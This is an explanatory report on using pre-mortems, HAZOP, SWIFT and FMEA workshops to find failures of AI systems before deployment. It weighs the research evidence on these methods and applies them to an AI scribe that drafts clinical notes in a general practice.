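# Pre-mortems, hazard workshops and frontline reporting in AI deployment risk assessment

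## What worst-case exercises are and what developer testing leaves to the deployer

A worst-case exercise is a structured session in which people who know a piece of work describe in advance how a new system will go wrong in it. Engineers in the chemical and defense industries have run such sessions for decades. An organization about to deploy an AI system can run them too, with its own staff and users.

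The *developer* is the organization that builds and tests the AI model or product. The *deployer* is the organization that uses it in its own work, such as a hospital or a city council. The deployer's *frontline staff* are the people who work with the system or its output day to day, such as nurses, clerks and social workers. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. For example, if doctors who are running late sign software-drafted medical notes without reading them, that is a hazard even if no draft has yet been wrong. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system, or people's use of it, goes wrong, such as the software leaving a penicillin allergy out of a note.

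*Developer-side evaluation* means testing by or for the developer before release. It includes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and the safety reports that developers publish.

Worst-case exercises take staff away from other work, so it matters whether they find failures that the developer's own testing misses, and whether those findings change anything, such as a purchasing decision, a launch date or a software setting.

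### Imagining, testing and reporting

People can learn about a failure by imagining it beforehand, testing for it, or reporting it after it happens. Imagining failures takes few resources and can cover situations that would be unsafe to stage, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur, and some imagined failures will never happen. Testing measures failure rates only for the tasks the tester chose. Reports describe real events, but someone has to notice the failure first, and by then it may have harmed a patient or customer.

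Reports alone also cannot show how common a problem is, because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback from US healthcare providers who used software that drafts their notes. They found signs of risk to patients from transcription errors, most significantly errors about medication and treatment, but left the size of that risk to further study.

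The methods for imagining failure are much older than today's AI. The US military formalized failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, according to *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, from the engineering society IEEE. In FMEA, analysts list each way each component can fail and rate the consequences.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop that applies prompts called guide words to each part of a design, originated at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. In *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of an ICI safety adviser, Flavell-While traces it to the production manager Ken Gee, who spent three days a week for four months going through every aspect of a planned phenol plant and found many hazards that would otherwise have been missed. In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018) dates the fully developed method to a trial on a boiler plant in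 1968. By then, ICI had abandoned a new vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up and wanted to avoid another such failure.

The pre-mortem is a lighter exercise in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007) described it for business readers in *Performing a Project Premortem*.

Aviation supplied the model for reporting. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.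 NASA opened this confidential, voluntary reporting system in April 1976 and has since received over 2.3 million reports.

People have doubted whether these methods change decisions for nearly as long as the methods have existed. The US Department of Defense, in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), conceded that probably the greatest criticism of the technique was "its limited use in improving designs". It blamed analyses done too late or in isolation from the designers. Crawley saw some evidence of the same problem in the chemical industry, where companies may treat a HAZOP as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions it calls for.

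### An AI scribe in a general practice

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry list with more than 88 such products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

A general practice in England that is about to introduce an ambient scribing product can consult two pieces of guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service there. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for adopters, and *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* covers the handling of patients' information. A consultation that broadly follows this guidance goes through these steps.

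| Step | What happens | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The clinician tells the patient that a scribe is in use, and the patient may refuse it. They talk, and the clinician may carry out an examination. | Patient and clinician see and hear everything. The scribe receives only the sound. |
| Recording | A microphone or smartphone captures the speech. | The supplier or the practice stores the audio, depending on the product. |
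| Transcript | Speech recognition turns the audio into text. | The clinician, if the product displays it. |
| Draft note | A language model condenses the transcript, usually to a template, and may add clinical codes or a letter. | The clinician. The patient sees it only if the practice arranges that. |
| Sign-off | The clinician checks the draft, corrects it and approves it. | The clinician, who can still compare it with memory and perhaps with the transcript. |
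| Patient record | The note enters the record. The practice may then delete the audio and the transcript. | Staff with access to the record see the note alone. |
| Later care | Another doctor, a pharmacist or a hospital acts on the note or the letter. | They see what the note contains and have no sign of what it left out. |

Catching errors in the note depends almost entirely on the clinician's sign-off. NHS England holds the clinician accountable for the note's accuracy and asks for a check every time. Once the clinician has signed, the practice may delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deleting them protects privacy but also removes the best evidence for spotting an omission later.

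Errors that the clinician misses can spread widely. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) calls the scribe a "gateway technology" because other software, including other AI tools, has to work with the notes it produces.

### What the tests cover

Vendors test their scribes, sometimes on a large scale. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a vendor-affiliated study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the consultation, in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

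Independent researchers test scribes in much the same way, with reviewers comparing a recorded consultation with the note produced from it. Draper and colleagues had actors play eight consultations and gave the recordings to seven commercial scribes. Every product made errors, and 83.8% of all errors were omissions. Hallucinations were rarer but more often serious, with 18.8% rated very relevant to the patient's care or potentially fatal, compared with 5.3% of omissions. Error counts also varied by topic. Notes of a consultation about a rash, in which the diagnosis was uncertain, had a median of five errors, while notes of one about headaches had a median of zero.

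Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

A workshop could not have produced these figures, but they come from tests on chosen recordings, and the rates depend on the set-up. Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient record, whereas many real installations fill in the patient's identity and the date automatically. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the failure rate from 31.3% to 24.8%, so this one feature of the local installation may change the rate by 6.5 percentage points.

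The reviewer's standard strongly affects how many errors are counted. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer the same evidence, it confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A practice therefore learns little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless it knows how each vendor counted errors.

### What the tests leave open

Some failures depend on conditions that do not exist until a particular practice installs the product, such as its connections to other software. If the scribe does not link to the practice's record system, clinicians copy and paste its notes, and an error-free note can end up in the wrong patient's file. NHS England calls integration essential, partly for this reason.

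Users differ as well. Some clinicians will come to trust the drafts and stop reading them closely. If a product accepts typed instructions, a user can push it beyond its intended purpose without meaning to. An accent or speech disorder that the software handles badly may be rare in one practice's population and common in another's.

Patients may also withhold sensitive information when an always-listening device is present. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey in which a meaningful proportion of patients said they might do so. Comparing the note with the transcript cannot reveal the omission, because the patient never mentioned the missing fact.

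NHS England wants clinicians to check each note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and whether they have that time depends on the practice's appointment schedule. When the system is down, they have to write the notes themselves, perhaps after months of not doing so. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro want researchers to study how care adapts when the scribe fails. They also argue that writing a note is part of how a clinician reasons about a case. If so, a practice that hands the job over may also lose some of that reasoning.

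The same level of accuracy can be fine for one task and dangerous for another. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reviews 774 cases of AI use, 261 of them harmful, and attributes much of the trouble to the gap between the performance a task needs and the performance a model can realistically deliver. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail but not for a court transcript. A developer can measure how accurate the model is, but the deployer often decides which task it is used for.

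The same is true outside medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world, and testing before deployment cannot reveal every way it might fail.

### Who knows what

An older argument is that developers' imagination is more at fault than their tests. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) conjectured that developers often fail to foresee harms because of "failures of imagination", a phrase they took from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. They looked at 35 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2020 asked researchers to add a statement on the possible harms of their work. Some researchers counted only war or mass disaster as harm, or only obstacles to deploying the technology.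 Others passed the responsibility to later engineers and users, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt. Boyarskaya and colleagues urged researchers to bring in people a system may affect, along with experts such as social workers.

This evidence is weak. The sample was small and came from researchers describing methods, not from companies testing a product for sale. A vendor that pays 50 doctors to read notes has already followed part of the advice. The evidence also does not show that frontline staff would imagine failures any better, which only experiments and field studies can settle.

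It seems clear that frontline staff and developers would imagine different worst cases. A receptionist knows which clinics always overrun and a nurse knows which letters nobody reads, but a developer can't easily find out either.

The practice may also not know how the product behaves. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe produced summaries of similar length whatever the scenario, even though one consultation lasted about five minutes and another about eleven. A doctor who doesn't know this has no reason to worry about long consultations and would probably not raise them in a workshop. The developer can also retrain or redesign the product, while the practice can mostly decide only whether to use it, for which appointments, and with what checks.

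The safety standards for health software in England divide the work in roughly this way. The supplier writes a safety case for the product under DCB0129. Under DCB0160, the practice writes its own safety case and maintains a hazard log, which lists hazards with their controls, owners and status. NHS England advises adopters to ask for the supplier's safety case. If the practice reads it before holding its own workshop, it does not have to guess what the developer already knows.

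## The pre-mortem and the experiments on it

A medical practice that has read its supplier's safety case still has to find out what its own doctors, nurses and receptionists know about how the scribe might fail. Probably the easiest way to ask them is a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the scribe has failed and explain why. It takes about an hour and requires no engineering background. Psychologists and management writers widely recommend pre-mortems, but there is little research behind them, and the best-known figure, a 30% gain in correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome, comes from a misquotation.

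### How a pre-mortem runs

Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the method, has published the procedure at least twice, in a 2003 book and in his 2007 article. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for staff of the US National Weather Service, condenses the version in the book. The two versions differ a little. Together they give these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan. For a scribe, that means which product, which appointments, and who checks the notes and when.
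2. The leader announces that the plan has failed. In the 2003 version, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The crystal ball is too cheap to show the cause.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of. The 2003 version allows three minutes. Klein especially wants the reasons that people would normally keep to themselves because it might be impolitic to mention them.
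4. Going round the room, each person reads out one reason, and the rounds continue until the lists run out. In the 2007 version the project manager goes first.
5. The team or its manager revises the plan. In 2003 Klein had the team deal with the two or three most worrying reasons and arrange another meeting for the rest. In 2007 he had the project manager review the list after the session.
6. Every three or four months, the team takes out the list again, so that it notices problems as they emerge.

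Contractors at US nuclear sites took up the method soon after the 2007 article and added rules of their own. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 position paper from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), allows up to 20 minutes for writing down reasons and forbids talking during that time, because in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people dominate and the others follow. It also explains that people should read out only one reason at a time because, if the first speaker read out a whole list, the next might have nothing left to add. The contractors like to invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. For a scribe, that might be a pharmacist who acts on the practice's letters but never sees a consultation.

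Klein has since added variations. His online course, ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, includes a "double-barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing. That seems a fair addition for a medical practice, because doctors also make mistakes when they type their own notes.

### Two explanations of why it would work

*Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* gives two reasons why the exercise might help: it frees knowledgeable people to use their imagination, and it legitimizes doubts. These are separate mechanisms that need separate tests, though people often treat them as one.

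The first works through the wording of the question. Klein thinks that people who ask themselves what could go wrong still assume, without noticing, that the plan will work, which restricts their search. If the leader instead declares that the plan has failed, participants can no longer answer "nothing much" and have to explain a failure rather than predict one. Psychologists call this *prospective hindsight*, explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

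The second mechanism is social. A team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, according to McKinsey Quarterly, and someone who raises problems then can seem disloyal. In a pre-mortem, finding a flaw is the assigned task, so the person who finds one looks clever instead of difficult. McDermott (2023) describes a class Klein taught at a 2022 conference. Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

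Klein's best anecdote involves the same reluctance. A team was preparing new algorithms for military air-campaign planners, and one member said nothing during a lengthy kickoff meeting. In the pre-mortem he said that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on certain laptops in the field, so the software would take hours to run when users needed quick results. It then emerged that the developers had already built a powerful shortcut, which they too had been reluctant to mention.

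If the exercise works because of its wording, it should help even a person sitting alone. If it works by giving people permission to dissent, it should help only where people are holding something back and have a reason to. Experiments on university students mainly test the wording, because students judging a plan that a researcher has handed them have little to lose by criticizing it. Permission probably matters more in a general practice, where a receptionist may have to contradict the senior partner who chose the scribe, but researchers have tested its effect less.

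Under either explanation, the method prevents harm only if the team thinks of more reasons for failure than it otherwise would, some of the extra reasons are good, someone changes the plan because of them, and the change averts a failure.

### More reasons

Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested prospective hindsight in 1989. According to Collins's review, *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Collins also calls the academic literature on pre-mortems "thin".

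This is the only research that Klein cites in the 2007 article, where he describes it as finding that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out the discrepancy. Someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten has produced 30% more, but the extra three may all be wrong. The nuclear contractors reprinted Klein's article as an attachment and told their readers that studies had shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. Anyone who sees the figure in a training course should read it as an increase in the number of reasons listed.

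Whether a pre-mortem even produces more reasons depends on what it is compared with. Mitchell and colleagues compared certainty with possibility. A manager is more likely to wonder whether announcing that the plan has failed works better than asking directly for the worst case, and two experiments at Michigan Technological University tested this. In the first, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, some with a pre-mortem and some with a worst-case prompt. Neither the number of reasons nor the number of solutions differed significantly. In the second, 82 people, some alone and some in groups, worked face to face on a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons.

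The unfamiliar plan might explain the difference, but this is a guess because the two experiments differed in several ways at once. If it does, the result would be more relevant to a first AI deployment, which is also unfamiliar. In both experiments, the two prompts drew reasons from different categories, so a team with time to spare might gain something by using both prompts.

### Better reasons

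It is hard to judge whether a reason is correct while the project is still in the future. *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) avoided this problem by using a past project. The study is the strongest evidence in favor of the method.

According to Collins, the researchers recruited 101 experienced program managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team trained in either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The panel also checked whether the lists included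 the serious risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario.

The pre-mortem teams found more quality risks than the other teams and were better at finding the ones missed in the historical case. The second result comes closest to Klein's claim, because the right answers were known from what had actually happened.

There are still reasons for caution. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were between 17 and 25 teams, or about ten for each technique, and they all worked on the same scenario. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation version, reports that the pre-mortem did better "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it did not in others.

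A bigger difficulty is that brainstorming is a weak baseline. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott) cites a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together came up with fewer unique ideas than people who worked separately. If members of the pre-mortem teams first wrote their lists alone, as Klein's procedure requires, some of their advantage may have come from writing separately. A practice could get that benefit by asking staff to write down what might go wrong with the scribe, without having them imagine that it had already failed.

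EFCOG, the nuclear contractors' group, reviewed 39 pre-mortems of real projects at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, without a control group. A session took about three hours and produced between 11 and 60 risks, for a total of 1,232. The projects' official registers later contained 425 risks, of which 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and the rest from later activity-by-activity reviews.

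EFCOG's conclusion that the pre-mortem finds "the vast majority" of risks is generous, because the pre-mortem came first and could list the obvious risks, leaving later reviewers to add only what it had missed. The figures also leave out any risk that both exercises missed, a problem for every kind of hazard workshop. The contractors found that the later reviews turned up major, moderate and low risks in roughly the same proportions as the pre-mortems had, so the quarter that the pre-mortems missed was not limited to trivial risks. EFCOG suggests that the later teams may have known more about their projects by then, or that their checklists helped them focus.

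Asking people to use their imagination may also produce a narrow range of answers. Quinn, Campbell and Keane (2019), in *The Expected Unexpected & Unexpected Unexpected*, gave people everyday scenarios and asked them to think of something unexpected. Most answers stayed close to the details in the scenario and named familiar disruptions. The order of the sentences weakly influenced what people mentioned. This was not a pre-mortem, and the participants had no special knowledge of the events. But if staff behave similarly, a briefing that dwells on hallucinations will lead them to name hallucinations, and fewer will think of a note pasted into the wrong patient's file.

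Another question is whom the reasons blame. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in all, far more than any other work on the method. The participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or solved anagrams (85). Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome that wasn't described as good or bad, or skipped the exercise.

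People who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. The difference was clearest when they were compared with people who had imagined success. Psychologists have long known that people take credit for good results and excuse bad ones, and apparently they also do this for results that haven't happened yet.

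It is hard to say how much this matters for an organization. A person who predicts basketball games has little control over them, and nobody in these studies had colleagues in the room to object to a lame excuse. Still, the two sample reasons that Klein quotes from a session at a very large company fit the pattern. One executive blamed the imagined failure on the chief executive's retirement, and another blamed it on a government agency's revised policies. Both reasons are plausible, but the team could not have fixed either problem. In a medical practice, the equivalent would be "the supplier's update broke it". That may well turn out to be true, but a list of only such reasons would leave out the appointment schedule that gives doctors no time to read the drafts.

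### Less confidence

Better reasons change a plan only if they make someone less confident in it, and most of the laboratory work has measured that confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza epidemic. The five conditions included listing pros and cons, listing cons alone, and the pre-mortem. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group.

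Keysor and colleagues later compared imagining failure directly with imagining success. They gave 53 students a plan that required everyone at a university to change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure ended up less confident than the control group, by a large margin of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference, but with so few participants the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. Gandhi and colleagues, who have no connection to Klein, also found lower confidence after imagined failure, using different tasks.

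The drop in confidence seems real, but its value is less clear. It is an improvement if people had overrated the plan, and a loss if the plan was sound. A discouraging enough exercise would lower confidence in either case. The lockdown and password experiments did not establish which case applied, because nobody carried out the plans.

The rebound in the 2010 study also matters because a team that has found the problems and written a solution beside each one may become too confident in the plan before it has carried out any of the solutions.

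### Changed plans

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did much to popularize the pre-mortem, guessed that a plan about to be adopted would survive the exercise but "probably be tweaked" in ways everyone would recognize as beneficial (quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem*, 2017). He did not expect pre-mortems to stop bad projects, but he thought they offered a large benefit for little effort.

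Evidence is mixed on whether teams make even these small changes. In the torpedo experiment, the panel judged that pre-mortem teams proposed more effective changes than brainstorming teams. But proposing changes was part of the assignment, and participants gave up nothing by recommending them, since none had promised a board a launch date.

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams with more at stake. The teams, which had 68 members in total, held pre-mortems early in a year-long project to develop a video game. On average, a team found 17.8 different reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent the failures. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as too many levels. Most teams wrote down solutions for their main problems, but "surprisingly few" revised their plans to scale the design back.

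Without a control group, we can't know from the study whether teams that skip the pre-mortem scale back even less often. But people in the study did name a serious problem and its remedy, then carry on as before. The remedy they avoided was also the one that required giving up something they wanted. A practice might likewise add a line to the staff guidance about checking drafts, which is easy, but still use the scribe in long or complicated consultations, because excluding it from them would mean giving up part of what the practice paid for.

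Gandhi and colleagues also gave participants a chance to improve their results after the exercise, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. Those who had imagined failure were no more likely to take that chance than the others.

A defender of the pre-mortem could fairly reply that this was hardly Klein's method. There was no team or leader, nobody read reasons aloud, and no manager had to revise a plan. Klein himself worries about poor imitations. In 2019 he wrote a manuscript on the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who have taught finance. In *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the Capital Allocators podcast, the three discuss how to run the exercise properly and when it falls short.

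The defense is somewhat convincing, because the online studies left out the steps that give people permission to dissent. An experiment showing that the full procedure changes more plans than a diluted one would strengthen it. Without such evidence, anyone can explain away a disappointing pre-mortem as a misused one. Moreover, the ten game teams did work as teams on their own plans, with an experienced pre-mortem researcher among the investigators, yet most of them kept their designs as complex as before.

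### Fewer failures

The only experiment that counted actual mistakes took place on an outdoor challenge course. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets from Michigan Tech's officer training corps completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short version of the pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. They took no longer overall. A later write-up of what appears to be the same experiment reports 52 cadets and the same pattern of results.

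Comparing each team with itself was sensible because it controls for differences in ability between teams. But the tasks were short, and the cadets saw the results of their planning almost at once. A practice may not learn for months that the scribe dropped an allergy from a note. By then, the staff who foresaw the problem may have left, and their warning may be in a file that nobody opens.

It is also unclear whether imagining failure was the helpful part. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, tested a more optimistic exercise with 119 teams of three, who had to solve as many puzzles as they could in a fixed time. Some teams first discussed five set questions about what they expected, what result they wanted, what might help or hinder them, and how they would proceed. On average, these teams seemed to perform and communicate better than teams that went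 straight to the puzzles. Perhaps almost any structured pause before starting work improves the work. To find out, an experiment would have to compare the pre-mortem with another structured pause of equal length, and nobody seems to have done this for performance.

The only evidence from real projects is testimony. Miller, writing with a colleague for the Atlantic Council, recalls leading a team that reviewed a couple of dozen US military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and says the team learned something new from every pre-mortem. Klein reports that the air-campaign software became highly successful. People who run an exercise and believe in it are poor judges of what would have happened without it, and articles recommending pre-mortems rarely mention projects that failed despite holding one.

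Much of the research also comes from people close to the method. Klein co-wrote the 2010 study with Elizabeth Veinott, who later worked on the Michigan Tech studies of passwords and game teams. That is no reason to dismiss their results, several of which were unflattering to the method. But the torpedo experiment and the studies by Gandhi and colleagues deserve extra weight because other researchers ran them, and the findings of the experiment and those studies differ on whether the method leads to useful changes.

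### Pre-mortems on AI systems

No published experiment seems to have compared a pre-mortem with any other method on a real AI deployment, though some publications recommend pre-mortems. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), for instance, advises organizations to hold them to foresee and plan for worst cases in the use of AI, but does not test the idea. It likens pre-mortems to the wargames that defense and intelligence agencies already run.

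The nearest thing to an experiment is a survey, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to read either a description of a use of generative AI or a description that also included a failure. Those who read only about the use had to name something that could go wrong, say how likely it was and describe a possible consequence. This resembles the contrast between predicting a failure and explaining one, but the survey supplied the failure, whereas people in a pre-mortem have to invent it. The workshops in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) tried out an AI tool as a brainstorming aid, which is a separate question.

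Managers may also have reason to hesitate before skipping the meeting and asking a chatbot why the project failed. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions would divide a set of forecasts about basketball games and world events. The models' predictions matched the real points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have, even for the basketball games, where the model had read every report that the forecasts drew on. The test concerned disagreements between a model's own forecasts, not the causes of real failures, so it is only indirect evidence about pre-mortems. But it suggests that a fluent list of decisive factors can be a poor guide to which factors will matter.

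Clinical teams, at least, can evidently do pre-mortems. Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues (2017), in *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, held written pre-mortems on a new nursing program at five US Veterans Affairs facilities. Staff imagined that the program had been rolled out and had failed, then wrote down reasons without discussing them, so that everyone would feel comfortable contributing. Almost the same procedure could be used for an AI scribe.

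A health service introducing one scribe at, say, sixty practices could run the missing experiment at little cost. Half of the practices, chosen at random, would hold a pre-mortem. The other half would meet for the same length of time and silently write answers to the question "What could go wrong?", so that the two kinds of meeting differed only in the declaration of failure. The service could then count the practices that changed a setting, a schedule or a launch date because of the meeting. Some months later, auditors could compare a sample of recordings with the signed notes, provided the practices had kept the recordings that long.

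## HAZOP, SWIFT and STPA applied to AI systems

A pre-mortem collects only the failures that participants think of. If nobody at the medical practice considers the step where the scribe turns its transcript into a draft note, the list will contain no failures from it. Engineers have more systematic workshop methods, in which the team writes down how the system works and then asks the same few questions about each part of that description. These workshops take longer than a pre-mortem and need a leader who knows the method. Engineers developed the oldest ones for weapons and chemical plants, and safety researchers disagree about how well the methods suit AI.

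### How a HAZOP runs

In a HAZOP, a team divides a system into parts, or *nodes*, and states what each node should do. It then applies guide words such as NO, MORE, LATE and OTHER THAN to find ways each node might do something else. ICI and a chemical industry association published the first guide to the method in 1977, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). The current international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers the process from preparing the sessions to following up their results.

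The procedure is close to an algorithm, with one loop inside another. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe four stages, which expand into these steps:

1. Set the scope and choose a team that knows the system's design, operation and maintenance. For a scribe, this might be a doctor, a nurse, a receptionist, whoever looks after the practice's computers, and someone from the supplier.
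2. Draw the system and divide it into nodes, each with one function.
3. Take the first node and write down its intent.
4. Pick an attribute of the node, such as the content or timing of what it produces, and combine it with a guide word. The combination describes a *deviation*. LATE, combined with the draft note, gives a draft that arrives too late.
5. If the deviation could happen, record its causes, its consequences and the safeguards already in place. If the safeguards are not good enough, record an action and who will carry it out.
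6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every guide word and attribute, then go back to step 3 with the next node.

A note's path through the practice, from the consultation to later care, has seven steps. Applying eight guide words to each step gives 56 combinations, which would take the team nearly five hours at five minutes each. The team can skip combinations that make no sense, but a small practice would probably still want to pick one or two nodes. The step from transcript to draft note is a good choice because the language model condenses the conversation at that point and can lose or invent information.

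The intent of that node could read: "Within a minute of the consultation ending, produce a draft note for the right patient that contains every fact in the transcript that matters to the patient's care, and nothing else." The worksheet below is an invented example.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No draft appears. | The supplier's service is down. | The clinician writes the note from memory, perhaps hours later. | The clinician can type. | Show a warning within a minute. Keep a blank template ready. |
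| MORE | The draft is far longer than a clinician would write. | The template has too many headings. | The next doctor overlooks the important line. | The clinician can shorten it. | Cut the headings nobody uses. |
| PART OF | The draft leaves out a penicillin allergy. | The patient mentioned it in passing. | Another doctor prescribes penicillin. | Clinician's check | Compare allergies and drugs with the transcript before signing. |
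| AS WELL AS | The draft includes an examination that never happened. | The template has an examination heading, and the model fills it. | A later doctor relies on a normal finding that nobody made. | Clinician's check | Remove the heading for telephone consultations. |
| REVERSE | "No chest pain" becomes "chest pain". | The model drops the negation. | The patient has needless tests. | Clinician's check | Ask the supplier how often this happens. |
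| OTHER THAN | The draft gives the patient a symptom that belongs to her daughter. | Three people were talking. | The record supports a wrong diagnosis. | Clinician's check | Read every line against the transcript when a relative is present. |
| EARLY | The software drafts the note before the consultation is over. | The clinician stops the recording when the patient stands up. | The note lacks the worry that the patient raises at the door. | Clinician's memory | Stop recording only when the patient has left. |
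| LATE | The draft arrives after the next patient has come in. | The service is slow at busy times. | The clinician checks it at the end of the day, with a faded memory. | None | Measure the delay in a trial and set a limit. |

The PART OF and AS WELL AS rows describe omissions and hallucinations, which testers already count. The practice does not need a workshop to learn that these errors happen, though it may need one to find the local remedy, such as a different template for telephone calls. The EARLY and LATE rows depend on how the practice's doctors end a consultation and how busy the service is on a Monday morning, so a test on prepared recordings would probably show neither.

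Four rows rely on the clinician's check, and the deviation in the LATE row weakens that check. A team that fills in the worksheet one row at a time can easily miss the connection.

### SWIFT and FMEA

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker alternative to HAZOP. The team looks at a whole system, or a large section of one, without using a grid of nodes and guide words. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *SWIFT* recommends four to eight people, including a leader and a note-taker. The leader announces a category, such as human error, equipment malfunction or emergencies, and anyone can ask a question beginning "What if". The note-taker writes down all the questions before the team answers any, so that discussion doesn't interrupt the flow of ideas. For each question, the team then records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation. At the end of the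 category, the leader goes through a checklist drawn from past accidents and other sources to catch anything the team missed.

In the guidance's example of pumping fuel from one ship to another, someone asks what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank. The only safeguard is the operator's training, so the team recommends an independent check. Staff at a medical practice could ask almost the same question about pasting a note into the wrong patient's file.

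SWIFT is faster because the team does not go through the same deviations for every component, but this also makes it hard to audit. A reviewer can see an empty row in a HAZOP, but a SWIFT record does not show which questions the team failed to ask. The Ministry suggests switching to HAZOP for sections where the consequences could be severe or the controls are very complex.

Its guidance is inconsistent. One passage tells the leader to circulate the checklist before the session, and another says the experts should not have it. Holding it back seems wiser, because a checklist could narrow people's ideas in the way Quinn and colleagues observed.

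In FMEA, by contrast, analysts take one component at a time and work forward from each failure to its effects. For a scribe, the components would include the microphone, the speech recognizer, the language model and the link to the patient record. Many teams then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

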